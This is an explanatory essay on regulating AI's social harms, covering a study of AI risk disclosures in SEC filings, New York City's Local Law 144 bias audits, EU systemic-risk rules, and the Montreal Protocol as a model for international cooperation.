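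Language models did most of the classification. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and every passage about AI in the filings, and had to support each label with a quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents, and the two agreed closely on the type of risk (a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 out of 1). Two models from one company may make the same mistakes, so the human checks are more reassuring. A person labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages and also agreed closely with Opus (0.92 and 0.89). But if those 100 incidents were representative of the 1,901, only about nine were social system harms, which is a small sample for the category that matters most.

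The choice of 24 types has a larger effect on the results. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead, the share of social system harms that companies missed fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. If a warning about any AI harm counted, companies would have missed 33% of social system harms and 20% of system failures. They defend the finer categories because, with broad ones, a warning about inaccurate chatbots would count as disclosing damage to public information. That seems right, but the finding that companies neglect social harms in their filings is firmer than the 2% disclosure rate for those harms. The 67% rate for system failures is probably too high, because nearly half of the matches they checked relied on a general statement such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed."

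The most likely reason for the gap is that filings have to record only what might cost investors money. If a company violates someone's privacy, she can sue or complain to a regulator, and the harm becomes a cost to the company. When a search engine weakens a country's independent press, most of the people harmed have no claim against anyone. Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe companies' costs, so they can't rule out that companies failed to disclose some harms that were costly to them. Even when filings disclose a system failure, they often describe the company as the victim. For 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, the relevant passages named nobody but the company as harmed.

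The mine law avoided this problem because it had no materiality threshold, so companies had to report each serious violation however little it affected the share price. A similar law for AI could require companies to list every recorded incident, but someone would first have to record the incidents. Government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, while no one makes comparable inspections of how search engines affect press freedom.

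*Whose Risks Count?* measured what companies disclosed, not whether disclosure made anyone safer, though there are signs that disclosure changed little. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer to what had happened. Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times, but only 6% of these disclosures came within a year of a similar incident involving the same company. Nearly all of the new disclosures came after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that companies were reacting more to the general alarm about AI than to their own failures.

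### Bias audits in New York

New York City has tried to make employers measure harm to people other than investors. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

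The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. This can miss large differences in how the tool treats applicants. The invented hiring tool described earlier gave interviews to 60% of applicants who lived near work and 30% of those who lived far away. If 70% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants live far away, the tool selects 39% of the Black applicants and 48% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.81. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so many employers would be satisfied. The audit would not report the gap between near and distant applicants. Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a very low ratio and go on using the tool.

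Few employers have published the required documents. In 2024, researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere had 155 students look for them on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used automated tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has one that falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

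The city agency that enforces the law had much the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller published an audit in December 2025 that called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the agency had found one, according to a compliance guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, as the law required, according to a statement from the comptroller's office that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

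Poor detection also weakens the penalty. If an agency finds only one violation in seventeen, a fine deters an employer only if it is more than seventeen times what the employer gains by ignoring the law. The fine for a first violation of Local Law 144 is at most $500, while publishing an unfavorable audit could help a rejected applicant sue.

Some of this is easy to improve. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, so that failing to answer would be a violation. New York's experience is evidence against audits that rely on employers to identify themselves, but not against compulsory audits in general. Counts of published audits can't show whether the law has made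 hiring any fairer.

### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union regulates some social harms directly. Two of its laws require companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the term has a different meaning in each, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*.

The Digital Services Act applies its systemic-risk rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must consider four kinds of risk: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to children, public health and wellbeing. A change to Google's search engine that threatened independent media in an EU country would fall within these categories.

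The AI Act instead defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, for instance through its effects on health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread widely through products that companies build on the model. The law presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

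Some harms fit this definition badly:

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act's systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered explicitly | Arguable, since older models discriminate too |
| False statements by chatbots | Covered if a very large platform uses the chatbot | Doubtful, since advanced models make fewer |
| Environmental damage | Arguable, through its effects on health | Arguable, since the largest models use the most energy |

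An official code of practice from July 2025 narrows the focus further by naming four risks that developers of the most advanced models must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers should also consider risks to fundamental rights, but these are not on the main list. One argument during the negotiations against giving these rights risks equal weight was that doing so would make providers' costs harder to predict.

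Hacker and colleagues make a strong case that the link to the most advanced models is a mistake. A model could stop counting as a systemic risk because a rival released a better one, even if just as many people still used it. A modest hiring algorithm could shut the same applicants out of hundreds of firms without coming near the computing threshold. (Hiring tools will face separate rules for "high-risk" systems.) Hacker and colleagues accept that a regulator may have good practical reasons to focus on a few large developers, but they want lawmakers to state those reasons rather than imply that other models pose no systemic risk.

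The Digital Services Act uses a broader definition of systemic risk, based on an open-ended list. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues say this lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what counts as systemic risk. Each platform also writes the first assessment of its own risks.

The European Commission has taken some enforcement action. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users to watch videos, without first assessing whether it might be addictive. The Commission opened a case, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days and by August had made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers. X was fined for breaking transparency rules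 rather than for failing to reduce systemic risk, although researchers need the data to detect such risks. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge that part of the AI Act.

The TikTok case is encouraging because the regulator acted before the app had spread across Europe. But the company had launched one identifiable feature and could easily remove it. It would be much harder to withdraw a recommendation system that a platform's whole business depends on.

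### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

Governments can also solve a structural problem that crosses borders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the gases the treaty first targeted has almost ended. In 2022, a UN scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

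One reason is that the problem was easier to solve than it looked. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that it would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if no other country did the same. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The few large chemical companies that made most of the CFCs could also hope to sell the substitutes.

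The treaty gave reluctant countries two reasons to join. A fund paid poorer countries for the cost of switching from CFCs, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country would save 10 by staying out, but would lose 0.2 in trade for every country that had joined. With 20 members it would lose 4, so it would stay out. With more than 50, it would do better to join. Trade restrictions like these can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, because joining becomes more attractive as others join.

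AI has some of the same advantages. Few companies can make the most advanced chips or train the most capable models, and large data centres are hard to hide. Countries that agreed on limits could refuse to sell chips to those that didn't.

AI differs greatly from CFCs, however. Negotiators could agree on quantities of CFCs to cut because a molecule does the same damage whoever releases it, whereas the same AI model can help one person find a job and another run a scam. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air, but no instrument measures damage to public debate. Companies had a substitute that kept food just as cold, but a government that slows AI development may believe it is giving up economic growth or military power. The treaty is therefore a better guide to limiting computing power, which inspectors can count, than to addressing most of the social harms that filings miss.

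### Why some rules work better

Three things seem to matter most: who pays for the change, who can see whether people comply, and who can punish those who don't.

| Rule or audit | Who could see a failure | Who could make it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety reports | Government inspectors, then investors | Investors and the mining regulator |
| Face-analysis audits | Outside researchers | Customers and the press |
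| AI warnings to investors | Mostly the company itself | Investors, if the harm costs them money |
| Local Law 144 | Mostly the employer itself | A city agency that found few violations |
| Montreal Protocol | Scientists measuring the air | Trading partners |

The cost of complying also helps to explain the results. Better face-analysis software helped sales, and the Montreal Protocol compensated poorer countries. Mine owners, however, improved safety even though it reduced output. Five cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest asking of any proposal who would find out if a company ignored it, and what they could do about it.

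New rules also create incentives. In 2011, the SEC advised companies to disclose their cybersecurity risks. Before that, companies that warned of such risks were more likely to suffer a breach later, so investors could learn something from the warnings. Citing earlier research, Allmendinger and colleagues report that the link then weakened because companies had begun to issue warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. If every company gives the same warning, investors can't use it to identify the careless ones.

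Companies can also avoid being covered by a rule. OpenAI, which did not file with the SEC, was linked to more AI incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. Even the Montreal Protocol had cheats. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The treaty survived because the cheating could be detected from another country, unlike an employer's quiet decision that its hiring software is exempt.

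A successful rule can cause a different harm. The gases that replaced CFCs spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce those too. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr without the consent of the people in them. The Dutch rules on childcare benefits were also meant to protect the public, in that case from fraud.

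The companies that a rule affects usually know the most about it and have the most to gain from weakening it. This is why regulators sometimes come to serve the industries they oversee, a problem called *regulatory capture*. For example, applicants rejected by a hiring tool are scattered and may not know it exists, while the vendor can afford to attend every consultation. A reform meant to correct an imbalance of power can therefore reproduce it, which resembles Wolff's account of how practices drift in favour of the powerful.

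Outside scrutiny of the regulator can help. The New York City agency might have kept reporting that nearly every employer complied if the state comptroller had not checked the same companies. The comptroller's office was independent of both the agency and the employers, and it published its findings. But it could only recommend changes, so applicants must still rely on the agency to keep its promises.
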